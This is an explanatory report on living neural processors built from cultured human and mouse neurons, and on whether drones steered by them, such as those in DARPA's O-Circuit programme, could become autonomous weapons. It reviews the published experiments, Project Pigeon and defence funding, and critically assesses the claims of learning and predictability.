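# Living neural processors in autonomous weapons, and the predictability of military drones

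## What is a living neural processor, and what makes a weapon autonomous?

A living neural processor is a device in which nerve cells, grown outside a body, do part of the work of a computer. Electrodes beneath the cells deliver information as small electrical pulses and record the cells' electrical activity, which software turns into commands. Laboratories have used such devices to move the paddle in a video game and to drive mobile robots. In May 2026 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began looking for teams to build one that guides a drone by smell. The solicitation, *Organoid Cytomorphic Intelligence Resulting from Convergent Understanding and Information Transfer (O-Circuit)* (2026), calls the living part a biological processing unit (BPU), a term this report uses for any living neural processor.

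If a later version of such a drone carried a weapon, the commander who launched it would have to predict where it would go and what it would strike. Her prediction would depend partly on a film of cells whose connections change with use. Governments already disagree about "meaningful human control", the standard that people must keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a weapon's use of force. A living processor would add a new issue to that debate. The processor exists and the unarmed drone is a funded programme, but the armed drone is conjecture. No publicly known weapon contains a living processor, and DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2026) mentions no concrete plans for passing the work on to the armed forces.

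### Growing a neural culture

The living part is a neural culture, a flat layer or small three-dimensional lump of neurons that a laboratory keeps alive in a dish. The neurons come from the brains of animal embryos or from human stem cells. The human cells are usually induced pluripotent stem cells. Laboratories make these by returning adult cells, such as skin or blood cells, to a state from which they can become almost any tissue. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that used neurons from both sources to play a simplified game of Pong. The mouse neurons were firing in synchronised bursts after 14 days in the dish, while human neurons made by one of two methods took 73 days.

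*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), from the Australian company Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describes the process more fully. The researchers treat stem cells with chemicals that block particular growth signals, which turns the cells into neurons typical of the cortex or the hippocampus. After 30 or 40 days, they freeze the cells in liquid nitrogen. To start a culture, they thaw a batch, reject it unless more than 90 percent of the cells are alive, and place up to 200,000 neurons in a tiny drop on an electrode array, a chip that can both stimulate the cells and record from them. Some chips already carry a layer of astrocytes, the brain's support cells. A one-day dose of a drug stops any cells that are still dividing. The culture then matures for 60 days at body temperature, and they replace half of its nutrient fluid three times a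 week. The whole process, from stem cell to usable processor, takes about three months.

Upkeep continued during the experiments, with staff changing the fluid by hand every day or a pump doing it for them. Cortical Labs builds the pump, the warming chamber and the electronics into a machine called the CL1, which outside researchers can rent over the internet. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, used one in Melbourne from Dresden. They report about 800,000 human neurons over 64 electrodes, 60 of them available to the user. That is more than 13,000 neurons per available electrode, so the machine records the activity of groups of neurons and misses most of what individual cells do.

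An organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue culture that reproduces some features of an organ, in this case the brain. *Functional Neural Networks in Human Brain Organoids* describes the usual way to grow a cortical organoid. Researchers first block two signalling pathways so that stem cells become early nerve tissue, then add growth factors that keep the precursor cells multiplying, and later add others that speed up maturation. The organoid contains excitatory and inhibitory neurons as well as support cells, which makes it more like a real cortex than a flat culture is. However, it usually lacks blood vessels and immune cells, and it stays immature.

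### One pass round the loop

A culture alone in a dish fires, but its firing has no effect on anything outside. It becomes a processor when engineers close a loop around it. Zhou and colleagues did this with a simulated animal searching for food by smell on a six-by-six grid, a convenient example because it is a toy version of the task that DARPA has set. They write one pass as

*y* = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*)))

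where *x* is the sensor reading, *e* the encoder, *b* whatever the biology does, *d* the decoder and *y* the command.

The sensor reading is −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if straight ahead, and +1 if to the right or behind. The encoder is software that converts this number into a pulse rate, scaled linearly between a minimum and a maximum. With limits of 4 and 40 pulses per second, one of the settings that worked, "left" becomes 4, "ahead" becomes 22 and "right or behind" becomes 40. All the electrodes in a central patch of the array then deliver these pulses simultaneously.

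The pulses make nearby neurons fire, and those neurons set off others. Each firing is a spike, a brief jump in voltage that an electrode can detect. The decoder, also software, counts spikes in three regions spaced evenly around the central patch, one each for "move forward", "turn left" and "turn right". It picks the region that is most active relative to its own idle level, and the simulated animal carries out that region's action.

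The culture receives feedback based on a score for each step. Finding food scores +2, hitting a wall scores −0.2, and any other step is scored by whether the smell has grown stronger. After a positive score, the culture receives five regular bursts of pulses. Otherwise, it receives irregular pulses at randomly chosen electrodes. In the best settings, the stimulation lasted two or four seconds and the feedback twice as long, so each step on the grid took six or twelve seconds.

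The encoder sends the same pulses to the whole central patch, and the three output regions are equally far from it, so the electronics don't link a rate of 40 to a right turn. The encoder and decoder also stay fixed throughout a trial, so if the animal gets better at finding food, the tissue has changed.

DARPA's drone would use much the same loop, but the input would come from a biological odour sensor instead of a single number, and the output would go to the drone's navigation system. Living cells would only partly control the drone, because a conventional computer may process the signals on the way, but DARPA requires the core steering information to come from the neural activity. DARPA prefers the BPU to be on board but allows it to be on the ground with a radio link.

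The electronic half of such a loop can be extremely regular. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the CL1's programming interface, which starts a pulse on an idle channel within about 80 to 120 microseconds of accepting the command and delivers identical current on every trial. The paper lists "deterministic biological responses" among the things the interface does not guarantee. An engineer can therefore be sure that the cells have received the same stimulus without knowing whether they will respond the same way.

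### Why a culture learns differently from an artificial network

The answer can change because the synapses change. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, and its strength depends on its history. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) reviews how this works. Heavy use depletes the sending cell's store of transmitter and alters its calcium level, which briefly changes the synapse's strength. More lasting change often depends on the NMDA receptor, a channel that passes much current only if the transmitter arrives while the receiving cell is already excited. In the best-known pattern, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. Slower processes adjust many synapses together to keep the overall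 firing rate steady, and neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones.

A neural culture changes even when it has no task and nobody is stimulating it. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the tissue's state at each step depends on its previous state and an input, which may be feedback, the tissue's own last response, or nothing.

Engineers train an artificial neural network by calculating how a small change to each connection weight would affect the error on a set of examples, then adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The result is a list of numbers. What the numbers mean is often obscure, but engineers can freeze the list, copy it to a thousand machines and load last month's version if this month's malfunctions. Experimenters have no such list for a culture, because a few dozen electrodes cannot read the strength of each synapse, let alone set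 it. They choose the pulses and rely on the tissue to reorganise in a useful direction. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues use "training" only for artificial networks and "learning" for cultures. They found that good settings for the encoder carried over to fresh cultures, although each new culture still had to learn the task.

It is not fully settled why regular pulses should work as a reward. Kagan and colleagues built DishBrain on the free energy principle, the theory that any self-organising system acts to make its input less surprising. They therefore gave the neurons a short, predictable burst of stimulation for a hit in Pong and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation for a miss. Patel and colleagues, two of whom work at Cortical Labs, concede that this approach can make it hard to interpret or falsify claims about which biological mechanism produces the learning.

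Some demonstrations do not require the tissue to learn anything. In reservoir computing, researchers treat the culture as a complicated filter, leave its synapses alone and train only the software that reads its responses. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* describes its work as encoding and decoding, and leaves organoid learning to later experiments with feedback. A claim that brain tissue "reads Braille" therefore does not establish that the tissue learned, since the improvement may be in the software.

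Schottlender and colleagues used the two approaches one after the other. They recorded the culture's responses to images of the digits 0 and 1, trained a decoder on those responses, froze the decoder, and then applied feedback meant to alter the culture. This is awkward because the frozen decoder was fitted to the tissue as it was before the feedback. With four of their five combinations of encoder and decoder, the best accuracy was lower with feedback than without it, although some of those combinations had only one to three sessions. They also had to exclude certain electrodes from their best configuration because of drift, a change over time in how a system responds to the same input.

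### Chips, simulated flies and headsets

Three other technologies appear under much the same headlines as living processors, and the differences matter for anyone trying to predict a drone.

A neuromorphic chip is a silicon chip that copies the brain's use of spikes and places memory beside computation, which saves power. Intel's Loihi chip can adjust its own connection strengths during use, by rules modelled on those of real synapses, so adaptation alone does not make a processor alive. Unlike living tissue, the chip needs no feeding, and Patel and colleagues judge that neuromorphic hardware is currently more scalable and robust. DARPA excludes neuromorphic hardware from the O-Circuit programme.

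A simulated insect brain is a program. In September 2026 a hobbyist who goes by SpikeCalls showed a small drone controlled by a simulated fruit-fly nervous system with 166,700 neurons. Antipov (2026) covered it in *Мухе дали камеру и четыре мотора. Получился летающий нейроконтроллер*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. The line above the article announced that a fly's brain had lifted a real drone into the air for the first time, but the article itself is more careful. The model is based on a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The map lacks the exact properties of each cell, so programmers have to supply the electrical behaviour mathematically. An open palm shown to a camera made the drone climb, a fist made it hold its height, and a lowered hand brought it down. Nobody has independently checked the hobbyist's claim that no ordinary flight controller was helping.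 Even if the claim is true, the system contained no living cells. A programmer can in principle restart such a model from an identical state and replay the flight, whereas a culture of living neurons cannot be reset in this way.

A brain–computer interface connects a machine to a person's brain. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describe it as a system that converts the activity of the central nervous system into an artificial output. A pilot with electrodes on the scalp, or under the skull, could steer a drone this way. Unlike those in a neural culture, the neurons would belong to a person who knows what the mission is and can answer for it. The worry is whether the machine has decoded the pilot's intention correctly.

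This report covers only neural cultures. It excludes insects and other animals that carry electronics, as does DARPA's solicitation.

### When a weapon is autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, both selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This excludes a missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by a pilot, and a surveillance drone that only marks vehicles on an operator's screen. A person usually still launches an autonomous weapon. The definition does not depend on what the controlling computer is made of, so using living cells would not affect whether a weapon counts as autonomous.

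A drone can be autonomous in flight, in navigation or in choosing targets, but people often call it "autonomous" without saying which. Autonomy in flight means staying in the air without a pilot's constant control. The flight controller of an ordinary camera quadcopter adjusts four motors many times a second, so the craft hovers when the pilot lets go of the sticks. Autonomy in navigation means finding the way with nobody steering, as DARPA's drone will have to do to reach the source of an odour up to 50 metres from its starting point. The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the third kind, autonomy in choosing targets. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, circles over an area until it detects a radar's emissions and then dives on the transmitter, although no operator has selected that particular radar.

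A machine can have any of these without the others. In O-Circuit, the BPU would handle navigation. DARPA encourages teams to use existing drones and navigation systems, so conventional electronics would presumably still keep the machine in the air. The programme's stated aim is to detect, identify and locate chemicals, with no mention of attacking what the drone finds.

With a smell-guided drone, though, the gap between navigating and choosing a target is narrow. The drone ends up at whatever is giving off the vapour it follows, rather than at coordinates set by a person. DARPA lists ammonia among its examples of explosives precursors, but ammonia also comes from fertiliser and livestock sheds. If such a drone carried a warhead that went off on arrival, its navigation would select the target and the machine would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system, even though the cells were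 doing nothing different.

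## What have neural cultures been shown to do?

The published experiment that most resembles DARPA's smell-guided drone used a simulated grid of 36 squares. In other experiments, neural cultures have kept a simulated aircraft level, returned the ball in Pong and balanced a virtual pole. The better-controlled studies give good reason to think the cells changed in ways that raised the score, but the gains were modest, and some vanished within an hour. In the most publicized demonstrations, it is hard to tell how much of the skill came from the cells rather than the software around them.

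### From a flight simulator to Pong

In 2005 Thomas DeMarse and Karl Dockendorf connected rat neurons to a flight simulator. The neurons controlled the aircraft's pitch (the tilt of its nose) and roll (the tilt of its wings). *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review of such work, reports that the cultures learned to keep the flight stable over time. This task is quite different from DARPA's, because the neurons had to keep the aircraft level, which an ordinary camera drone's flight controller already does, and did not have to find anything.

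Some early cultures controlled movement without learning. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008) mentions cultures that had controlled a simulated animal or a mobile robot with no defined goal. In other set-ups, the simulated animal avoided obstacles or followed objects, but its behavior was deterministic. An engineer can produce such behavior by choosing which electrode drives which movement, so living neurons that steer a robot away from walls may not have learned to do so.

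Kagan and colleagues designed DishBrain to measure learning directly. Eight electrodes conveyed the position of the Pong ball by which one pulsed and how fast, from 4 to 40 times per second. Firing in one part of the chip moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down. Each session lasted 20 minutes. The main measure compared the average rally (the number of hits before a miss) in the first 5 minutes with that in the last 15.

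Nine mouse cultures played 101 sessions and eleven human cultures played 138. In 160 further sessions, run as controls, the paddle followed signals from a dish of nutrient fluid with no cells, signals from cultures that received no information about the ball, or random noise from a computer. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved, and in the last 15 minutes their average rallies were longer than those of every control group.

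In the first five minutes, the human cultures did significantly worse than the empty dishes and the random paddle, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. By the end, they had more rallies of over three hits than the random paddle, but not significantly more than the empty dishes or the uninformed cultures. The cultures improved within a session, but in a follow-up over three days, Kagan and colleagues found no significant improvement from one day to the next.

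### Balancing a pole for 20 seconds

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave 16 organoids grown from mouse stem cells the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The pole, like a ruler on an open palm, falls unless something keeps correcting it. The team posted a preprint in 2024, and *Cell Reports* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026.

The researchers first stimulated individual neurons to find which ones reliably set off which others. They then chose two neurons to receive the angle of the virtual pole and two whose firing would push the cart. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. If the last five attempts had gone worse on average than the last twenty, the organoid received a short burst of training pulses at other neurons. It received no training pulses while balancing the pole. Each cycle was 15 minutes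 of attempts followed by 45 minutes of rest.

The experiment compared three conditions. In one, the organoid received no training pulses. In another, five neurons received pulses in random order. In the "adaptive" condition, a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, tracked which pairs of neurons had received pulses before an improvement and chose those pairs more often.

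*Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the peer-reviewed paper, gives a success rate of 46 percent for adaptive training and 4.5 percent for random training. The preprint has nearly the same two figures, but they come from different kinds of experiment. When Robbins and colleagues switched between methods from cycle to cycle, the organoids reached proficiency in 22.8 percent of adaptive cycles, 4.4 percent of random cycles and 2.3 percent of cycles without training. The preprint's higher figure, 45.4 percent, comes from runs in which every cycle was adaptive. The like-for-like comparison is therefore probably 22.8 percent against 4.4 percent, still a fivefold difference.

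The researchers counted an organoid as "proficient" in a cycle if the 90th percentile of its balancing times exceeded 20.5 seconds, a threshold they derived from the best 1 percent of results from a random controller. An organoid could therefore pass if only about one attempt in ten lasted that long. Some did much better, and in one experiment balancing times rose from about 10 seconds to over 60.

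UC Santa Cruz reports that performance returned to its starting level after the 45-minute rest. David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, thinks more complex organoids might retain more of the skill. He also says the team aims to advance brain research, not to replace robot controllers.

### Following a simulated smell

Zhou and colleagues had their cultures steer a simulated animal with three possible smell readings and three possible moves. Earlier experimenters had mostly chosen the strength and timing of their pulses by rule of thumb, but Zhou and colleagues searched systematically for good settings. They tried four values each for the lowest and highest pulse rate, and three each for the current, the pulse width and the two settings that determine the length of a step, for a total of 1,296 combinations.

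They screened these on 16 human cultures, using a single episode of 30 steps. They then tested the best 64 combinations on ten other cultures, with four repeats of each. Five cultures played one episode of 150 steps, and the other five played five episodes of 30 steps with two-minute rests in between. The search took more than 4,000 hours and left 12 combinations that consistently beat the baselines. With those settings, 150 steps took 15 or 30 minutes, not counting the rests.

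The score was the share of the maximum reward that the animal collected. One baseline played back a recording of a culture's spontaneous firing in place of the living response. The cultures scored 3.6 times as much as this baseline in the single long episode and 5.6 times as much over the five short ones. They did better with rests than without, and the improvement was visible from the third episode.

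The claim that the cultures beat an artificial neural network attracted more attention. The network was a deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. The cultures' scores were 1.18 times as high in the long episode and 1.25 times as high in the short ones. Zhou and colleagues tried around 9,500 configurations of the network to find good ones, but they allowed it only as many steps as the cultures had. It could also learn from each step only once, whereas such networks usually replay stored experience many times. With up to 1,000 episodes, the network levelled off at about 0.75 of the maximum. It needed at least four times as many episodes as the cultures to match their score.

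The cultures learned faster with very little training, but the task hardly needs learning. Each of the three readings has one correct move, and a three-line program could follow the smell from the first step. Zhou and colleagues left out rule-based and table-based methods, judging these methods unable to capture complex learning dynamics. A learning program that stored one number for each of the nine pairings of reading and move would probably have been harder to beat.

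Zhou and colleagues also measured the fraction of the animal's moves that were correct for its current reading. Random choices would give about 0.33. The table gives the results for the five-episode runs, rounded to two decimal places.

| Group | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Best 10% of settings | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
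| Worst 1% of settings | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Best 1%, output regions reassigned | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Nutrient fluid without neurons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The top row is the evidence for learning, but it calls for some caution. The researchers chose these settings by their scores, which inflates the results, and most of the rise comes in the last episode. Even then, the animal made the wrong move almost half the time. In the best 10 percent, the rise is steadier but much smaller.

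For the fourth row, the researchers decoded recordings of the best runs again, with regions assigned to the wrong moves. On average, the improvement disappears. This is good evidence that the rise depended on where in the dish the activity occurred and was not just a general increase in firing. But when the researchers swapped only "left" and "right", about two thirds of the upward trend remained. Zhou and colleagues explain that the cultures had mainly learned when to move forward and had learned much less about which way to turn.

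With the worst settings, the cultures moved further from the correct answer as the episodes went on. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as real adaptation in an unhelpful direction. If they are right, the same feedback procedure can make the same tissue worse at its task when the pulses have the wrong strength or timing.

Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the improvement. The food appeared in the same sequence of positions in every episode, so the experiment did not test whether a culture that improved on one layout would do well on another. The rest between trials was as short as the rest between episodes, and Zhou and colleagues accept that effects of earlier stimulation may have carried over. They also avoid the word "memory" because their framework does not yet define it.

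### The robot dog, Doom and Braille

Cortical Labs later connected neurons to a robot dog. In *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, Nield (2026) reports that the neurons directed the dog towards a target on a simple map, but calls the technology "not particularly fast or efficient yet". He gives no success rate or comparison with a dog controlled by other means. He notes that the simulated navigation study had not yet been peer reviewed. Brett Kagan, the company's chief executive, told him that robots are already good at walking and acrobatics but struggle to decide where and when to act. This suggests that ordinary electronics moved the legs and the neurons chose the direction, although Nield does not say so explicitly.

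The dog shows that the loop can run through a physical machine, not only a simulated one. Without a score, it adds little evidence that the cells learn.

In 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a harder game than Pong, with corridors, enemies and weapons. Deni Ellis Béchard reports in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that the character wandered, met enemies and fired, but played clumsily and died often. The system came out of a hackathon with Stanford University, at which the independent researcher Sean Cole paired the neurons with a standard learning algorithm. The combination did better than the algorithm alone, and Béchard takes this as a sign that the cells contributed.

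The culture may have learned, but it could also have improved the result merely by adding noise. Learning algorithms often benefit from some randomness because it makes them try actions they would otherwise ignore. Cole could test this by replacing the neurons with a random signal that has the same firing statistics. Scientific American reports no scores and no such comparison.

*Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) reports that millimetre-wide human forebrain organoids at the University of Bristol processed touch data from Braille characters with up to 83 percent accuracy when researchers combined them. This was a sorting task, and the organoids did not control anything. The figure measures both how much information about the letter remained after passing through the tissue and how well the software recovered it.

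### Whether the cells or the software learned

Whether a drone's skill lies in its decoder or its neural culture affects how well people can predict the drone, because engineers can copy and restore only the decoder.

A trained decoder can make neural tissue appear skilled even when the tissue never changes. Suppose a culture always fires slightly more on its left side after a fast train of pulses than after a slow one. A decoder that starts with random settings will confuse the two at first. After a few hundred labelled examples, it will have learned the difference, and its accuracy will have risen from 50 percent to perhaps 90. A graph of this looks just like a culture learning, but only the software has improved. The culture only had to respond differently to different inputs, which many inanimate objects also do.

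The simplest safeguard is to fix the decoder before the trial begins. Zhou and colleagues did this, and DishBrain also used a fixed layout for the regions that moved the paddle. In the pole experiment, the neurons that pushed the cart kept their roles while a program learned which training pulses helped. The organoid did the balancing, but it depended on that program's training.

Even with a fixed decoder, the electronics might leak the stimulus into the recording and create a false link between input and output. A dish with fluid but no neurons tests for this. DishBrain's fluid-only dishes showed no learning, and neither did its dishes of electrically inactive living cells other than neurons. In the smell experiment, dishes without neurons got only about one move in ten right, far worse than chance, presumably because the decoder had almost nothing to count and kept issuing much the same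 command. This result shows that the electronics could not solve the task, but a dish without neurons is a poor substitute for a culture that fires actively and learns nothing.

A stricter control leaves the neurons in place but silences them, for example with a drug that blocks their synapses. If the system still shows the skill, the skill cannot come from communication between neurons.

Stimulation might also change the cells regardless of the feedback. Neurons that have just received thousands of pulses may fire more, or more evenly, and that alone might improve their performance. Researchers can test for this by giving living cultures feedback that is useless or unrelated to how they perform. Kagan and colleagues ran 486 sessions to make this comparison. Some cultures got the usual predictable pulses for a hit and random pulses for a miss. Others got silence in place of both, and others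 played on without interruption after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved over time. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that feedback shaped the cells.

The random pulses in the pole experiment served a similar purpose, and adaptive training clearly beat them. However, random training stimulated five neurons at a time and adaptive training only two, so some of the difference could come from the number of neurons rather than the choice of which ones. Zhou and colleagues report no control with living cultures given unrelated feedback, and adding one would strengthen the study considerably.

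Researchers connected a hydrogel, a soft polymer swollen with water, to a simulated game of Pong, and its play also improved. Robbins and colleagues cite the result as a reason to use proper controls and interpret apparent learning with care. The gel has no cells or synapses, and feedback has no meaning to it. But if electric current physically changes a material and the change lasts for a while, the material carries a trace of its past inputs, which may be enough to improve the score in a simple game.

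The gel result shows that a rising score in Pong does not by itself indicate anything specific to neurons. It does not refute DishBrain, whose own passive dishes failed to improve. However, a dish of nutrient fluid is a fairly weak control, since it probably keeps less of a trace of past current than a gel does. A stricter experiment would run neurons and gel in the same apparatus with the same feedback, then change the rules of the game to see which adjusts.

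### The argument over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues put the word "sentience" in the title of the DishBrain paper. They formally defined a system as sentient if it is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, but most readers take the word to mean the capacity to feel. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected in the same journal, *Neuron*, with *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. The DishBrain team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*.

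The paper states its definition of sentience openly, and an experiment can test whether a culture meets it. But the definition is so broad that a hydrogel that plays Pong might also meet it, depending on what counts as an adaptive internal process. Far more people also see a paper's title than a definition in its introduction. Rally lengths are not evidence that the culture feels anything. Kagan now discourages that reading, and told Scientific American that the system is not an animal, or "even as complex as an insect".

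The free energy principle, the theory behind the experiment, has a separate problem. Kagan and colleagues used the disorder of the neurons' firing as a rough measure of "surprise". It rose after random pulses and rose more after silence, yet of these two groups, only the cultures that received random pulses improved significantly. If avoiding surprise drives the learning, the cultures that received silence should have improved at least as much. Kagan and colleagues caution that disorder inside the culture need not match disorder in the stimulus, so this objection is not decisive. Still, one can accept that the cultures learned and doubt that the free energy principle explains it.

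### What the tasks leave out

The simulated smell was much easier to follow than a real one because it faded smoothly with distance from the food and the sensor always gave the correct direction. Outdoors, wind breaks a smell into patches, so a drone on the right course may detect nothing for several seconds, or it may detect a strong smell while heading the wrong way. Zhou and colleagues say it is unknown whether their method would work with continuous, more complex sensory input.

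The grid task also paused until the culture had responded. With the winning settings, each step took 6 or 12 seconds, including feedback. A drone flying at 5 metres per second would travel 30 to 60 metres in that time, and DARPA's odour source is at most 50 metres from the start. Without feedback, each decision would still take 2 or 4 seconds, in which the drone would fly 10 to 20 metres. Neurons can work faster than this, since Pong and the pole task both ran in real time. But those tasks also stopped while the culture received its corrections. The Pong ball disappeared for four seconds after a miss, and the organoids got their training pulses only after the pole had fallen.

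Mistakes did no damage in any of the simulations. The organoids dropped the pole repeatedly, and the software set it upright for another attempt. A drone that learned this way would need somewhere safe to fail, or it would have to learn in a simulator and retain the skill until the flight. Present evidence suggests that retaining the skill would be harder than learning it, because the organoids had lost theirs after 45 minutes of rest.

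## What have armed forces tried and funded?

In June 1943 the US government hired General Mills, a food company, to "develop a homing device" for a glide bomb. The company's device used a team of pigeons and reached the stage of a working simulator before the government dropped it. This is the nearest precedent for a drone steered by living neurons. An Australian national-security programme and DARPA have since put modest amounts of money into neural cultures, for stated purposes well short of a weapon.

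### Project Pigeon

In *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), the psychologist B. F. Skinner describes a first trial at the University of Minnesota in the spring of 1940. He strapped a pigeon into a jacket that left only its head and neck free and attached it to a motorised hoist. The hoist moved up, down or sideways as the bird moved its head. As the team pushed the apparatus across a room, the pigeon steered itself to grain at the centre of a bull's-eye on the far wall.

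The later design fitted into the nose of the Pelican, a winged glider missile. A lens projected an image of the ground onto a translucent plate, and the pigeon pecked at the target in the image. Four air valves rested against the edges of the plate. A peck in the centre opened all four equally, and the missile held its course. If the image moved even a quarter of an inch off centre, the valves on one side let in more air, and the difference in pressure determined which way the steering gear turned the missile. The lens and the valves did the jobs that an encoder and a decoder do for a neural culture. Neither learned anything, so the skill was clearly the bird's.

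Skinner's team rewarded the pigeons with a few grains at irregular intervals, which taught them to keep pecking for minutes without food. One bird held a simulated missile on one street intersection in an aerial map of a city for five minutes. The team also tested the birds in heat, cold, thin air, vibration and a makeshift centrifuge, and fired pistols near them.

The Pelican had room for three pigeons, each with its own lens and plate, and the engineers combined their signals. Skinner called this a majority vote and considered it an excellent guard against "momentary pauses and aberrations". If each bird lost the target one time in ten (an assumed rate, since Skinner gives none) and their lapses were unrelated, at least two of the three would lose it at once in only about 3 percent of cases. But three birds that had learned from the same photographs might well make the same mistake at the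 same moment, and the vote would not protect against that.

If the missile was falling towards two ships, one pigeon might peck at one ship while the rest pecked at the other, and neither choice was wrong. The team punished the bird in the minority, and it immediately switched to the other ship. This made the pigeons agree, but it did not make them any more likely to choose the better target.

Skinner planned to train some birds on a class of targets, such as ships at sea, and others on a single target that reconnaissance aircraft had photographed. Only a missile guided by the first group would have been an autonomous weapon by today's definition, because those pigeons would have picked which ship to hit. For the second group, a person would already have chosen the target.

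An animal follows the cue people have taught it, which may not be what they want it to find. Skinner repeats a story that during the First World War, British submarines released food in the English Channel to teach gulls to follow submarines. The gulls then followed British and German submarines alike. They were still useful to a lookout on shore, who only needed to know where to look, but a missile would have to distinguish between the two. A smell-guided drone would have the same problem if it couldn't distinguish a bomb workshop's ammonia from a farm's.

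### Why the government cancelled it

By December 1943 three pigeons were steering a simulator that followed a moving target across a room. In January 1944 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that had paid for the work, refused to extend the contract. Skinner blames poor communication. Because of secrecy, the team had received only a rough description of the signal the Pelican needed, and it had collected its data with the wrong settings.

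The team took new data to the specialists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were working on the Pelican's controls. One of them calculated that the device could not produce the signals Skinner reported, and predicted that the missile would "hunt", swinging from side to side until it lost the target. Skinner traced the discrepancy to pecks near the edge of the plate, which struck at an angle and let in less air than the equations assumed. He thought this problem was easy to correct.

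At the final hearing, Skinner brought a committee of senior scientists a pigeon in a black box, where it could peck at an image of the target. He planned to let each member look in through a small tube, but there was no time, so the committee asked him to take the lid off. The pigeon had been in its harness for 35 hours, the light almost washed out the image, and strangers were looking down at it, but it pecked steadily and accurately. The sight of a live pigeon at work amused the committee and seems to have hurt Skinner's case. The official letter said that continuing would "seriously delay" other projects with "more immediate promise of combat application".

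Skinner, who as the inventor had every reason to defend the project, presents the committee as dismissing good evidence because the idea seemed ridiculous. The committee's doubts were more reasonable than he allows. Any steering system can overshoot one way and then the other if its corrections lag behind the target's movement. The pigeons tracked well in the simulator, but secrecy limited how much its builders knew about the Pelican's steering, and so how closely they could copy it. Skinner reports no flight in which the birds steered a real Pelican, so the disagreement was never settled.

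After the war, the Naval Research Laboratory revived the idea under the name ORCON, for "organic control". Its researchers put a gold electrode on the tip of the pigeon's beak, so that a single peck on an electrically sensitive plate signaled the target's position. They tested the birds on film of a ship as seen from an aircraft approaching at 600 miles per hour. Skinner, summarizing the laboratory's reports, wrote that a single pigeon occasionally lost the target but otherwise tracked surprisingly well. He estimated, rather than found in tests, that a unit of three or seven birds would be about as reliable as the other parts of a guided missile of the time.

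Skinner had also kept 30 of the wartime birds to see how long they would remember their training. After six years without practice, they struck the right target at once. A pigeon is a much better component than a neural culture in this respect, because it has a complete brain and eyes that evolved together. The culture's advantages are its small size and, perhaps, low energy use.

### Australia's grant to the DishBrain team

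In 2023, the year after the Pong experiment appeared, an Australian security programme granted almost A$600,000 to continue the work, according to Monash University's *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures national defence funding*. Adeel Razi of Monash leads the project in collaboration with Cortical Labs. It involves growing around 800,000 brain cells in a dish and teaching them goal-directed tasks.

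The press described the DishBrain grant as military money, which may be only partly true. Tom's Hardware's *DishBrain Mixes Human and Mouse Brain Cells With AI, Receives Military Funding* reports that the US$407,000 came from the Office of National Intelligence, which coordinates Australia's intelligence agencies and is not part of the armed forces. However, the office shares the grant programme with the defence department. The Office of National Intelligence's *Funding for innovative intelligence research announced* (2023) describes the previous round as jointly funded, and RGS, the Australian government's research grants website, lists two streams, "Intelligence Challenges" and "National Security Challenges". According to RGS (2023), results for both came out on 19 July 2023. The DishBrain grant could have come from either stream.

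Monash says the project aims for continual learning, which means learning new tasks without losing old ones. Artificial networks are bad at this because training on a new task tends to overwrite what they learned before. Razi told Tom's Hardware that the team would use the grant "to develop better AI machines that replicate the learning capacity" of the living networks. On this description, the team would study and imitate the cells, and the resulting machine might contain none. Nothing in Razi's description of the project suggests the article's closing scenario, in which a drone decides to kill its human handler.

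### DARPA's plan and its budget

DARPA has a different reason for its interest, which is to save electricity. The programme's web page, *O-Circuit*, explains that AI systems need a lot of power, which is scarce where troops operate far from resupply. In its solicitation of 1 May 2026, DARPA notes that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. It wants living processors that outperform conventional electronics in "austere or electronically contested" places, where power is short or an enemy is interfering with signals. The comparison with the brain makes the technology look somewhat better than it is, because a dish of neurons can do almost nothing that a brain can.

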